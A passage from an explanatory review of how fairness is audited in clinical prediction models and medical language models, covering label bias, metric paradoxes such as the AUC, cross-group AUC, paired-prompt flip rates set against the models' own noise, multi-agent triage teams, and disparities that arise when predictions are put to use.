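Among patients at high risk of high total costs, Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on the method's logarithmic scale, which corresponds to about 1.4 times as much data for one group as for the other. For chronic conditions, the difference was not significant, and its 95% interval (−0.04 to 0.16) excludes a difference as large as the one for cost.

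AEquity therefore identified a biased outcome that researchers already knew about, but it is less clear how well it would detect an unknown one. A difference between groups does not prove that the outcome is wrong. In a national health survey, the method also found significant differences between Black and White participants for death within one year and within five years, although death is about as unambiguous as an outcome can be. The groups may have differed in their illnesses. AEquity could also miss an outcome that is equally wrong for both groups. The method also needs a better outcome to switch to. Gulamali and colleagues did not test the chest X-ray labels for this kind of bias because no more reliable labels were available.

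*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) studied models that outline an object in an image, such as a skin lesion or a tumor. People draw the outlines used for training and testing, and may draw them too tightly or too loosely for one group of patients. To measure the effect of such errors, the researchers used 30,000 photographs of faces. They left the outlines for men unchanged and shrank a chosen share of those for women. They measured performance as the overlap between the model's outline and the reference outline, divided by the total area the two cover.

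| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Gap measured with the altered outlines | Gap measured with the correct outlines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

An auditor with only the altered outlines would conclude that the disparity had shrunk slightly, when it had tripled. Parikh and colleagues call this the "biased ruler effect". As more of the outlines are wrong, the model learns to reproduce the error, so its predictions again agree with the faulty reference.

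Their method for detecting such errors trains the model on part of the data and applies it to the rest. It then counts the pixels where the model's confident prediction differs from the human outline, and compares the counts between groups. The suspected error rate for women was 3.1% with no altered outlines, 9.3% when a quarter of the outlines were altered, and 15.0% when half were. The rate for men stayed around 3%. The method also correctly showed that the women's outlines were too small.

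The method failed in several other situations. When the researchers altered all of the women's outlines, the signal weakened because the model had no correct examples of women to learn from. In microscope images of cells, where the altered outlines changed only about 4% of the pixels, the suspected error rate hardly moved. In photographs of skin lesions, the suspected error rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the researchers had altered any outlines. People may outline lesions less accurately on darker skin, or the lesions may be harder for the model to detect, and the method cannot distinguish between these explanations.

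The method is therefore most useful for errors that are common but not universal. In the cost example, however, every Black patient's bills understate the illness by the same proportion, so nothing in those bills would lead a model trained on them to make predictions that contradict them.

### When a model looks better for the disadvantaged group

The choice of metric can hide a disparity even if the recorded outcomes are correct. In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026) investigated a surprising result from their earlier work. Their model predicts which patients will still be filling opioid prescriptions three to six months after surgery. Only 1,175 of the 24,040 patients were Black, and other research has found that Black patients have worse access to opioids, so the researchers expected the model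 to perform worse for them. Instead, its AUC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients, a significant difference. A second model, for patients who had not used opioids before surgery, had AUCs of 0.71 and 0.59, but that difference was not significant.

The likely explanation is that the AUC depends on how much patients' risks vary as well as on the quality of the model. For example, suppose a model predicts every patient's risk exactly in two groups, and 20% of patients in each have the outcome. In the first group, half the patients have a risk of 15% and half have a risk of 25%. In the second, the risks are 5% and 35%. The AUC is 0.58 in the first group and 0.73 in the second, because patients who have the outcome are easier to distinguish from those who don't when risks vary more.

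Black patients in the opioid study did vary more, both in their predicted risk and in characteristics such as other illnesses. To test the explanation, Ladhania and colleagues matched each Black patient in the test data with the one or two White patients who were most similar overall, and recalculated the AUC.

| Patients | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.93 | 0.88–0.97 |
| All White | 0.86 | 0.85–0.88 |
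| White, one match per Black patient | 0.88 | 0.83–0.94 |
| White, two matches per Black patient | 0.89 | 0.86–0.93 |

After matching, the difference was no longer significant, and Ladhania and colleagues conclude that patient characteristics can explain much of the gap. The figures support a weaker conclusion, because matching only reduced the gap from about 0.07 to between 0.04 and 0.05, so more than half of it remained. The smaller number of White patients also made the interval much wider, which must account for some of the loss of significance.

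Sensitivity and most other metrics followed the same pattern as the AUC. The exception was specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag, which was lower for Black patients. The outcome was more common among them (26% against 20%), which probably raised their scores and led to more false alarms. The outcome is also a proxy label for persistent use, based on filled prescriptions. If some Black patients in pain could not get opioids, they would appear in the data as patients without persistent use. The researchers had no measure of how reliable the outcome was for individual patients, and they describe their results as consistent with bias in the data, not as proof of it.

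The study implies that an audit that flags a minority group only when its AUC is lower can miss a real weakness of the model, because a greater spread of risk in that group raises its AUC. In the example above, the model could lose so much accuracy in the second group that its AUC there fell from 0.73 to 0.58, and the audit would find no gap because this would match the first group's AUC. Ladhania and colleagues recommend reporting a matched comparison alongside any comparison of AUCs. A gap that persists after matching may be caused by something the researchers did not measure, such as income or insurance. The paper cites a study of kidney injury models in which matching did not reduce the differences between men and women.

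### Ranking within a group and between groups

An AUC calculated separately for each group has another blind spot, because it compares patients only with others in the same group. Hospitals generally apply one threshold to everyone. Take a model that predicts heart attacks and gives eight patients these scores:

| | Had a heart attack | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Group E | 90%, 70% | 30%, 10% |
| Group F | 28%, 20% | 8%, 4% |

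Within each group, every patient who had a heart attack has a higher score than every patient who did not, so both AUCs are a perfect 1.0. But if the hospital treats patients with a score of at least 50%, it treats both of the heart attack patients in group E and neither of those in group F. Comparing sensitivity would reveal the problem. So would comparing calibration, since the scores in group F add up to 0.6 expected heart attacks and two occurred.

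A cross-group AUC also reveals it. This is the probability that a patient from one group who had the event has a higher score than a patient from the other group who did not. It is 100% for heart attack patients in group E compared with healthy patients in group F. For heart attack patients in group F compared with healthy patients in group E, it is only 50%, because both heart attack patients have lower scores than the healthy patient whose score is 30%.

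With many groups, the number of such comparisons becomes hard to manage. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a single figure per group, the group-level AUC, in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*. This AUC covers all pairs of patients in which at least one belongs to the group. They tested it on PREVENT, an equation that estimates a person's ten-year risk of diseases such as heart attack and stroke, using the records of 166,088 people. They also calculated the concordance index, a measure related to the AUC that accounts for when each event happened.

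| | AUC within the group | Group-level AUC | Concordance within the group | Group-level concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.840 |
| Hispanic | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.841 |
| Not Hispanic | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.789 | 0.775 |

An audit that compared AUCs within groups would have found almost no difference by race or ethnicity, with gaps of about 0.01 or less, but the group-level figures differ by up to 0.08. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparisons within groups can hide substantial disparities.

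That conclusion seems right, but the new measure is hard to interpret. The model does worst for Asian and Hispanic people when judged by group-level AUC, but best for them when judged by group-level concordance. One possible reason is that the researchers could follow some groups for longer than others, which affects the two measures differently.

The group-level AUC also does not show whether the model ranks a group too low or too high. In the example with eight patients, it is 0.83 for both groups because the same cross-group pairs count towards both. An auditor who only compared the two figures would find no difference, even though the model fails every heart attack patient in group F. The pairwise version is harder to read but shows which group is at a disadvantage.

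### Why equal performance does not establish fairness

Pfohl and colleagues call equal performance an "unreliable measure of fairness" when the data are representative but reflect real disparities in health. Equal performance is not necessary for fairness because, as the example of groups C and D showed, even a model that predicts every patient's true risk exactly can have unequal sensitivity across groups.

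Equal sensitivity across groups also doesn't show that a model is fair. Suppose the symptoms of a disease are clearer in one group, so the best possible model would catch 90% of cases there and 75% in another group. The hospital's model catches 75% in both because its developers had little data on the first group. An audit finds no gap, even though a better model would catch another 15% of the first group's cases. To notice this, an auditor has to estimate the performance achievable in each group, for instance by training a separate model for each.

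The researchers used causal diagrams to work out which comparison removes the gap between groups when the model is as good as possible. The right comparison depends on how the groups differ. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Difference between the groups | Example | Comparison that removes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Different mix of patients, but the same risk for the same record | One group is older | Patients with the same record |
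| Disease more common in one group, but with the same signs | An infection spreads in one district | Patients with the same outcome, if the model does not use group membership |
| Different risk for the same record | One group cannot afford its medicines | Patients with the same score, if the model is the best possible for each group |
| Disease equally common, but with different signs | Symptoms differ between men and women | Patients with the same score, if the model is the best possible for each group |

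Equalized odds, which requires equal true and false positive rates across groups, compares patients with the same outcome. The best possible model is certain to meet it only in the second situation in the table. In the other three, an auditor who uses this metric should expect gaps even from an excellent model, and should investigate if there are none.

It is hard to know in advance which situation applies, and it can differ between tasks on the same population. In US census survey data, Pfohl and colleagues found that people's recorded features explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups when a model predicted high income, but little of the gap when it predicted enrollment in public health insurance, where information about race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group.

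These adjusted comparisons can also produce misleading empty results. A model that ignores group membership gives the same score to patients with the same record. If their true risks are also the same, the model's errors will be equal too, however bad it is. Suppose it performs very poorly for patients with kidney disease, who make up half of one group and a tenth of another. Comparing patients with the same record would show no gap, although the first group suffers far more of the errors. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using adjusted comparisons in addition to ordinary ones.

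An audit can also miss errors because patients are missing from the dataset. If both outcome and group affect who enters the dataset, even a model that fits the data perfectly for each group can be wrong about people outside the dataset. This could happen when one group comes to the hospital only in severe cases. Comparisons within the dataset will not show the error unless the auditor knows or assumes how people entered it.

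### Choosing from 62 metrics

*Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 publications and found 62 fairness metrics, only 18 of them designed explicitly for health care. Most (47) compare a model's performance between groups, which relies on the recorded outcomes being correct.

The other 15 use only the predictions. The simplest compares how often the model flags each group, which is of little use if one group is sicker. A refinement, conditional statistical parity, compares flag rates among patients who are alike in a legitimate respect, such as their other illnesses. This would have exposed the problem in the cost example, because the model flags all White patients with three illnesses and no Black patients with three. But the auditor has to choose the right condition, because the flag rates would be the same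 among patients with equal past costs.

Matos and colleagues judged how suitable each metric is for clinical use. They recommend comparing AUCs between groups to assess ranking, and plotting calibration separately for each group. They advise against the equalized-odds difference because it combines two kinds of error in one figure and is hard to interpret. They also advise against the cross-group AUC, which they say lacks a clear motivation and thorough clinical testing. Their recommendation to compare AUCs is the most doubtful. The opioid study and the PREVENT results show that AUCs can be equal, or higher for a disadvantaged group, for reasons unrelated to fairness. The cross-group AUC may need more testing, but it detects a failure that comparing AUCs between groups cannot.

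They also question whether equality is the right aim. An AUC gap between 0.90 and 0.80 may matter more or less to patients than one between 0.70 and 0.60. They suggest setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group. Under that rule, a model that catches half the cases in every group could fail an audit that would otherwise be empty.

Only one of the 62 metrics measures whether decisions based on the model do more good than harm. This is subgroup net benefit, which credits the model for each patient it correctly flags and deducts something for each false alarm:

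net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the outcome, and w is the decision threshold converted to odds. At the 30% threshold in the first readmission example, w is 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, so 100 false alarms cancel out 43 correct alerts. The net benefit is about 0.126 in group A and 0.089 in group B, equivalent to 12.6 and 8.9 correct alerts per 100 patients with no false alarms.

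A gap in net benefit is closer to what matters to patients than a gap in AUC. However, groups with lower prevalence will tend to have a lower net benefit even if the model serves them well. Net benefit also still depends on the recorded outcome. If that outcome is high cost, the formula counts extra help for a sick patient with low bills as a false alarm.

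## Paired-prompt experiments on clinical language models

The audits described so far compare different patients, who may differ in illness as well as group. Language models read and write text, which allows a more direct test. An auditor writes one case in two versions that differ only in the description of the patient, such as "a 47-year-old White male" and "a 47-year-old Black male", and compares the model's decisions. The flip rate is the share of such pairs in which the decision changes. Because the illness is the same in both versions, differences in health cannot explain a flip, and the auditor doesn't need to know the right decision.

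At a New York medical school, Omar, Soffer and colleagues ran one of the largest experiments of this kind. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups.

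Differences that large are easy to see, but smaller ones are harder to interpret because language models usually generate text partly at random and may give different answers to the same prompt.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often decisions change when the prompt stays the same. They tested an agent, a program in which a language model works through several steps. It judged how urgent a case was, ordered tests, reassessed the patient, prescribed medicine and wrote up the visit. The researchers ran each of 16 invented cases ten times with the same patient description and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run. Ten runs form 45 pairs, which gives 4,320 comparisons across all cases and decisions. The decision differed in 374 of them, or 8.7%.

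The disagreement rate ranged from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for advising caution, so some of that disagreement may come from a vague question. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, and most of the disagreement came from a few of the other 21 where the decision was borderline.

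Across six models, the pooled rates ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The lowest and highest rates both came from small models with about four billion parameters, so a hospital can't infer the noise from a model's size and has to measure it on its own system.

A pilot with four cases shows how noise can pass for bias. Changing the description to a Black woman on Medicaid altered 6 of 24 decisions, which looks like a finding until one learns that repeating the original description altered 5 of 24. (The researchers draw no conclusion about bias from the pilot, partly because one set of prompts had slightly different wording.)

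Auditors can reduce the noise by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words, to zero. This removed all disagreement between repeated runs in three of four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, but repeated runs of a model on an outside company's servers still disagreed in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking the majority decision of five runs removed only 39% of the main model's noise.

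Both methods also change the system being audited. At temperature zero, a model in effect always makes its more likely decision. If changing the patient's description raises the chance of intensive care from 45% to 55%, the decision flips every time, but if it raises the chance from 20% to 30%, the decision never flips. A hospital that runs the model at a higher temperature would miss the second effect by auditing at zero.

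### Why a real effect barely raises the flip rate

Suppose a model recommends intensive care with probability p for one version of a case and q for the other. If the auditor runs each version once, the decisions differ when the model says yes to the first and no to the second, or the reverse:

expected flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Running the first version twice gives two different decisions with probability 2p(1 − p), and running the second version twice does so with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these two noise rates is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting it from the expected flip rate leaves the part due to the patient's description:

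p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (q − p)²

Changing the patient's description therefore raises the expected flip rate above the average noise rate by only the square of the difference in recommendation rates. Suppose the model recommends intensive care for 20% of White patients and 30% of otherwise identical Black patients. Running the same prompt twice would flip the recommendation 32% of the time for White patients and 42% of the time for Black patients, an average noise rate of 37%. Changing the patient's race would flip it 38% of the time. The model recommends intensive care for ten more patients in every hundred because of their race, but the flip rate rises by only one percentage point.

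Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that a flip rate no higher than the noise is not evidence of fairness, because a small difference takes many cases to detect. A hospital that measured a flip rate of 38% and noise of 37% would need tens of thousands of cases to tell the two figures apart reliably, so it could not conclude from them that its model ignores race.

The auditor also has to measure the noise for both versions. If the probabilities were 70% and 80%, the flip rate would again be 38%, but the noise for the first version alone would be 42%. The real effect would seem to make the model more consistent if the auditor compared the flip rate only with the first version's noise.

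The square applies to each case separately, so effects concentrated in a few cases are easier to see. If the description reversed the decision with certainty in one case out of ten and had no effect in the others, it would add ten points to the flip rate. The average effect would still be ten points if all the reversals went the same way.

### Counting the direction of flips

Noise is equally likely to favor either version, whereas a consistent bias favors one. In the example with 20% and 30%, an auditor who runs 300 cases should find about 72 in which the model recommends intensive care only for the Black version and 42 in which it does so only for the White version. The signed paired test (McNemar's test) ignores the pairs with equal decisions and calculates how often a fair coin would split the remaining 114 so unevenly, which is less than 1% of the time. About 300 cases are enough for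 80% power here because the difference between the two counts grows with the effect rather than with its square.

The signed test can still miss effects that cancel out. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated 2,000 audits for each situation in the table, using probabilities based on their main model's decisions. The flip rates and noise rates are for 300 cases.

| Simulated effect of the description | Flip rate | Average noise | Flagged with 50 cases | Flagged with 100 cases | Flagged with 300 cases |
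|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| 10 points up in every case | 12.2% | 11.5% | 15% | 44% | 94% |
| 10 points up in half, 10 down in half | 11.7% | 11.1% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.2% |

In the last row, the description changes every patient's chances, but the test flags hardly more audits than it would if the description had no effect. This could happen if a model treated young women as less urgent than young men and older women as more urgent than older men. An auditor can test such groups separately if they suspect a pattern, or run each version of each case many times to estimate the effect on each patient.

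The researchers recommend four steps for a paired-prompt audit:

1. Run each version several times on the same cases, in random order.
2. Report each decision separately.
3. Show the noise for both versions beside the flip rate, and test the direction of the flips.
4. Use the same settings as the system in use.

A signed test also needs enough cases. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes a test of the chatbot ChatGPT Health on 60 scenarios, each under 16 conditions that included changes of race and gender, for 960 interactions in total. The researchers found no significant effect of race or gender on how urgently the chatbot advised people to seek care, but their confidence intervals did not rule out clinically important differences.

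### Gender swaps in emergency triage

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) created 9,346 pairs of cases from the records of a Boston emergency department, changing the patient's gender and first name within each pair. Five models assigned each case a level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The flip rate, the share of pairs in which the two cases received different levels, ranged from 9.9% to 43.8% across the models.

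The researchers had decided in advance to attribute flip rates of up to 5% to noise. When they repeated 499 unchanged cases with Gemini 3 Flash, only two decisions (0.4%) changed. They did not run this test on the other four models, but another part of the experiment gives a rough idea of those models' noise. There, the researchers removed name, age and gender from both versions, which should have made the two prompts identical. The last column of the table shows, for the original swap, the number of flips in which the woman was rated less urgent divided by the number in which the man was.

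| Model | Flip rate with gender and name swapped | Flip rate with name, age and gender removed | Woman less urgent / man less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

For the last three models, swapping the gender caused about as many flips as apparently identical prompts did, or fewer. Young and Matthews interpret these figures as evidence that removing demographic details does not reduce flips, but noise is a simpler explanation. The comparison is only approximate, since removing the age may make a case harder to judge.

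DeepSeek's results show why direction matters. The model's flip rate was almost the same in both conditions, but after a gender swap it rated the woman less urgent in about 8.2 of every 100 pairs and the man less urgent in 3.8, a net difference of 4.4. If that effect were the same for all patients, it would add only about 0.2 points to the flip rate. Among patients with chest pain, the model rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10.

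A calibration audit would not have found this skew. The researchers compared how often men and women assigned the same level were later admitted to hospital. For DeepSeek, the largest gap was 1.3 percentage points, well within their limit of three. A net shift of about four patients in 100 barely changes the admission rate among all patients at a level.

In GPT-4.1 Nano, opposite effects in different age groups may have cancelled out. Its overall ratio of 1.11 did not differ significantly from 1, but the ratio was 0.80 for patients aged 18 to 44 and 1.68 for those aged 65 and over. The age-group ratios are based on fewer flips than the overall ratio, so they are less certain.

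### Teams of agents

Some developers let several agents discuss a case before the system decides, in the hope that they will correct each other's errors. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether this also corrects bias. They took 120 real cases from the same Boston emergency department and changed only the patient's race. Each team consisted of five copies of one model, which first answered independently, then revised their answers in two rounds of discussion. A final step combined the answers into one decision. The researchers linked the agents in four ways:

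- Every agent read the answers of all the others.
- The agents formed a ring, and each read its two neighbors.
- The agents formed a chain, and each read only the one before it.
- One agent read all the others, who read only that agent.

The table shows the models' independent answers, before any discussion. Each of the 1,440 readings per model is the median of five agents' answers.

| Model | Flip rate | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent |
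|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 |
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.6% | 99 | 11 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 10.6% | 127 | 26 |

These flip rates are of the same order as the noise that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured with unchanged prompts, so the rates alone would not show that race affected the answers. The two studies used different models and decisions, so one rate can't be subtracted from the other. The direction of the flips does show an effect of race, because in all five models the answer to the Black version was more urgent in most of the flips, by ratios between 2.4 to 1 and 9 to 1.

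The teams' final decisions leaned the same way. The researchers ran each of the 20 combinations of model and team structure three times. Decisions for the Black version were more urgent on average in 57 of the 60 runs, and the gap was exactly zero in the other three. Run-to-run noise cannot plausibly explain such a one-sided result. But all 60 runs used the same 120 cases, so they are not 60 separate confirmations that the pattern holds for other patients.

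The average gap for each combination was between 0.02 and 0.07 levels, equivalent to a net two to seven patients in 100 moving up one level. Wang and colleagues also conclude that every model has at least one team structure that amplifies its bias, but the evidence for this is weaker because some of the increases are tiny. With all agents reading each other, Qwen3's gap grew from 0.044 to 0.047, a difference of one level in one of 360 pairs.

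### Why narrower checks come out empty

One case in the study concerned a 47-year-old man who had a fever two days after a medical procedure and had once survived a cardiac arrest. When the prompt described him as White, all five agents chose level 3. When it described him as Black, three chose level 2 and two chose level 3. After one round of discussion, those two switched to level 2, while the team given the White version stayed at level 3.

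A doctor who reviewed either record alone would have seen a reasonable decision and full agreement. The disparity is visible only when the two versions are compared, and in normal use a hospital has only one version of each patient's record. The agents' explanations would not have revealed it either. In an additional test, none of the 1,983 explanations from pairs with different final decisions mentioned race.

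Comparing accuracy by race would also have produced an empty result. In the 60 cases with a recorded triage level, the average error differed between the Black and White versions by at most 0.044 levels in any combination of model and team. Because the models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the nurses had, raising the urgency of some Black patients brought those decisions closer to the recorded level. For other Black patients, it moved the decisions further away.

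Wang and colleagues therefore propose a cross-version audit, in which the auditor runs the complete system once for each version of the patient and compares the final decisions. Unlike a test of the individual models, this covers how the agents affect each other's answers. The auditor still needs many cases and a signed test because of the noise.

For race, paired prompts had already revealed the bias in the individual models. The evidence that a team can develop a bias of its own comes from a smaller test in which the researchers changed the patient's sex. Qwen3 showed no disparity on its own. In teams with one central agent, recommendations for medical imaging shifted during the discussion in ten cases, each time in favor of the man, but the final decisions showed no disparity. This result, which the researchers call exploratory, suggests that an audit of final decisions can miss shifts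 during the discussion, but it is unclear whether they would affect patients.

### Which repairs worked

Telling the final step to ignore demographics changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 levels, in no consistent direction. Removing the patient's race from the final step's input did no better, because the five agents' recommendations already reflected it. Warning every agent about its own possible bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. For Phi-4, the average gap rose from 0.033 to 0.078.

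The researchers' preferred fix gives each of the five agents a different version of the patient (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or no race stated) and gives the final step a version without race. When all agents received each other's answers, the final gap between the agents given the Black and White versions was 67% to 94% smaller than the original teams' gap. In the chain, where agents received few of the other answers, the gap remained or grew.

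Those percentages compare two different things, because the repaired team makes only one decision per patient and so cannot have a gap between final decisions. A simpler repair, leaving race out of every agent's prompt, also rules out a gap, and it was about as accurate as the original teams. A cross-version audit of either repaired system must come out empty, because the patient's stated race no longer affects what the system receives.

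### From swapped words to real patients

All of these experiments indicate the patient's group with a word or a first name. Real records also contain clues to it in addresses, language and the way doctors write. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a model's output might change with such clues even if it doesn't change with an explicit label, so an empty result applies only to the label.

A changed word can also alter a decision for reasons unrelated to the patient's demographic group. When Young and Matthews replaced first names with others typical of the same gender and race, 9.9% of DeepSeek's decisions changed, and the changes had no clear direction.

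The prompts leave out much of what a triage nurse uses, such as how the patient looks, breathes and walks. The systems also don't resemble finished products. The five models in the gender study chose the same triage level as the hospital's staff in only 35% to 44% of cases, and the agent in the instability study had none of the safeguards a hospital would normally add, such as automatic checks on orders.

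A model can also treat both versions of a prompt equally and still make poor decisions. When Young and Matthews asked Gemini 3 Flash to reason step by step, it put 93% of patients in the most urgent category. Its flips were perfectly balanced between men and women, but its ratings were useless for deciding whom to treat first.

A model may be biased in a different direction from the staff who use it. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which Black men were 41% more likely than White women to receive too low a priority. The models in the race experiment tended towards more urgent care for Black patients. Wang and colleagues still consider this a harm because it makes care depend on identity and uses limited emergency resources.

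Researchers have also used paired prompts to study human decisions. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) describes a model trained to imitate the triage decisions in a French hospital's records. Changing the patient's gender produced consistent differences in the model's decisions, and the researchers found a similar pattern with the Boston records. They caution that conclusions about bedside care would first require further checks, such as having clinicians re-triage the same patients without knowing their gender. None of these experiments measured what nurses decide when they see a model's recommendation, so they cannot show whether the model's bias would offset or add to the nurses' own.

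## Observation of models in use: harms that arise after the prediction

The tests described so far examine only the model's output. The care patients receive also depends on several later steps, and a gap between the groups can open at each one even if the model treats them alike. The table shows invented figures for two groups of 100 patients, all of whom will return to the hospital unless someone helps them.

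| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would return without help | 100 | 100 |
| Get a score (95% and 85%) | 95 | 85 |
| Set off an alert (80% in both groups) | 76 | 68 |
| Staff act on the alert (60% and 50%) | 46 | 34 |
| Receive the care offered (80% and 65%) | 36 | 22 |

An audit counts only patients with a score, so it finds 80% sensitivity in both groups. But patients in group A are about 1.6 times as likely to get help as those in the other group, even though the groups differ by no more than 15 percentage points at any single step.

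### Who gets a score

Some patients never get a score because their hospital has no model. Chang and colleagues found that 86% of US hospitals in a larger system used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. In the 2025 survey, Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were six percentage points less likely to use predictive AI than those in less deprived areas, after accounting for size, finances and other characteristics. Neither survey measured whether the models do any good, so it is unclear whether patients lose anything when their hospital doesn't have one.

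Patients can also go without a score in a hospital that has a model. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic records, on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

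The researchers set the alert threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of the remaining cases. If the excluded patients count as missed, the share caught drops to 42% at the system with the most exclusions. Perhaps no model could have warned doctors in time about patients who arrived so ill. But if one group tends to come to the hospital later in the illness, the audit will leave out more of its cases.

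### Which alerts appear and which ones doctors act on

The largest available study of alerts comes from a New York health system. Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, analyzed 2.8 million alerts that 512 primary care clinicians saw during visits by 258,254 patients. The clinicians acted on 14.65% of them. When the researchers compared how the same clinician responded to the same alert, they found no significant difference by the patient's race.

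However, the mix of alerts differed between Black and White patients. Relative to alerts about preventive care, alerts about medication were less than half as common for Black patients as for White patients, and alerts about social circumstances, such as housing, were about two and a half times as common. Clinicians rarely acted on the social alerts. Care can therefore be unequal even if clinicians respond to each type of alert in the same way for every patient. Suppose they act on 20% of preventive alerts and 5% of social alerts. If one group's 100 alerts are 80 preventive and 20 social, clinicians act on 17 of them. If another group's are 60 preventive and 40 social, they act on 14. An audit that adjusts for the type of alert finds no difference, and one that does not adjust finds a gap of three points. Both results are correct, because the first audit compares responses to the same type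 of alert and the second compares responses to all alerts together.

Not all differences in alerts are unfair. Women were 12 times as likely as men to set off a screening alert rather than a preventive one, presumably because breast and cervical screening are mainly for women. The researchers tried to calculate how much of the unequal response came from the mix of alerts, but the results are unreliable. One estimate is an odds ratio of about 10²⁸, which they concede may reflect an unstable statistical model. Many of these alerts probably follow fixed rules, so the study is better evidence of how clinicians treat alerts than of how prediction models behave.

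Smaller studies of alert response often cannot support a conclusion about race. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 alerts about painkillers that may not suit a patient's genes. The comparison by race gave a p-value of 0.2, but only two alerts concerned Black patients. *Medication risk management and health equity in New Zealand general practice* found that doctors' responses to alerts were associated with the patient's gender. It found no significant association with ethnicity, but warns that it may have had too few patients to detect one.

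None of these three studies shows what would have happened without the alerts. *Mitigation of Racial and Ethnic Differences in Chlamydia and Gonorrhea Testing* provides better evidence because it compared three phases, the first without alerts. In that phase, the odds that clinicians tested a patient for these infections were 2.1 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. In the second, an alert recommended testing for targeted patients, and the ratio was still 2.09. In the third, the alert recommended offering the test to everyone, and the groups were tested at similar rates when it appeared. The way a hospital uses an alert can matter as much as which patients trigger it, although other changes between the phases may have contributed to the similar rates.

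### Appointments and scarce places

Hospitals also use predictions for scheduling. According to Chang and colleagues, 67% of hospitals with predictive AI used it this way in 2024, up from 51% a year earlier. A hospital could, for example, predict which patients will miss an appointment and book two of them into the same slot.

Suppose patients in one group miss 30% of their appointments, often because they have no car, and patients in another group miss 10%. The model predicts both rates exactly, and the clinic double-books everyone with a predicted rate above 20%. A patient from the first group who turns up has a 70% chance of finding someone else in the same slot, while a patient from the second group always has the slot alone. A calibration audit would be empty. It would stay empty even if longer waits led more of the first group to miss appointments and the clinic updated the model to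 match.

Scarcity can also make an audit out of date by changing the threshold. Say a readmission model flags 80 of 100 returning patients in each of two groups at a threshold of 30%. The nurses have time only for patients with scores above 50%, and 60 of the flagged patients in one group but only 30 in the other score that high. The audit at 30% is empty, but the visits go to twice as many patients in the first group. Auditors should therefore check the threshold that staff use in practice, which may change from week to week. (The care-management algorithm that predicted cost also decided who got scarce places, but there the score itself was at fault.)

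### How treatment distorts the next audit

Once staff act on a model's predictions, they change the outcomes that auditors later use to check it. For example, every patient in two groups of 1,000 might have a predicted readmission risk of 40%, which is exactly right if nobody intervenes. If a nurse's visit halves the risk, and nurses visit 90% of group A but only 30% of group B, then 220 patients are readmitted in group A and 340 in group B.

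The model predicted 400 returns in each group, so it now seems to overestimate risk in both, by three times as much in group A as in the other group. If the hospital responds by lowering group A's scores, these patients may lose the visits that kept them out of the hospital.

Treatment can also hide a real error, as in the earlier example of nurses who distrusted the scores. In the next table, it hides a gap between groups as well, because the nurses visit more patients in group B, whose risk the model underestimates.

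| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
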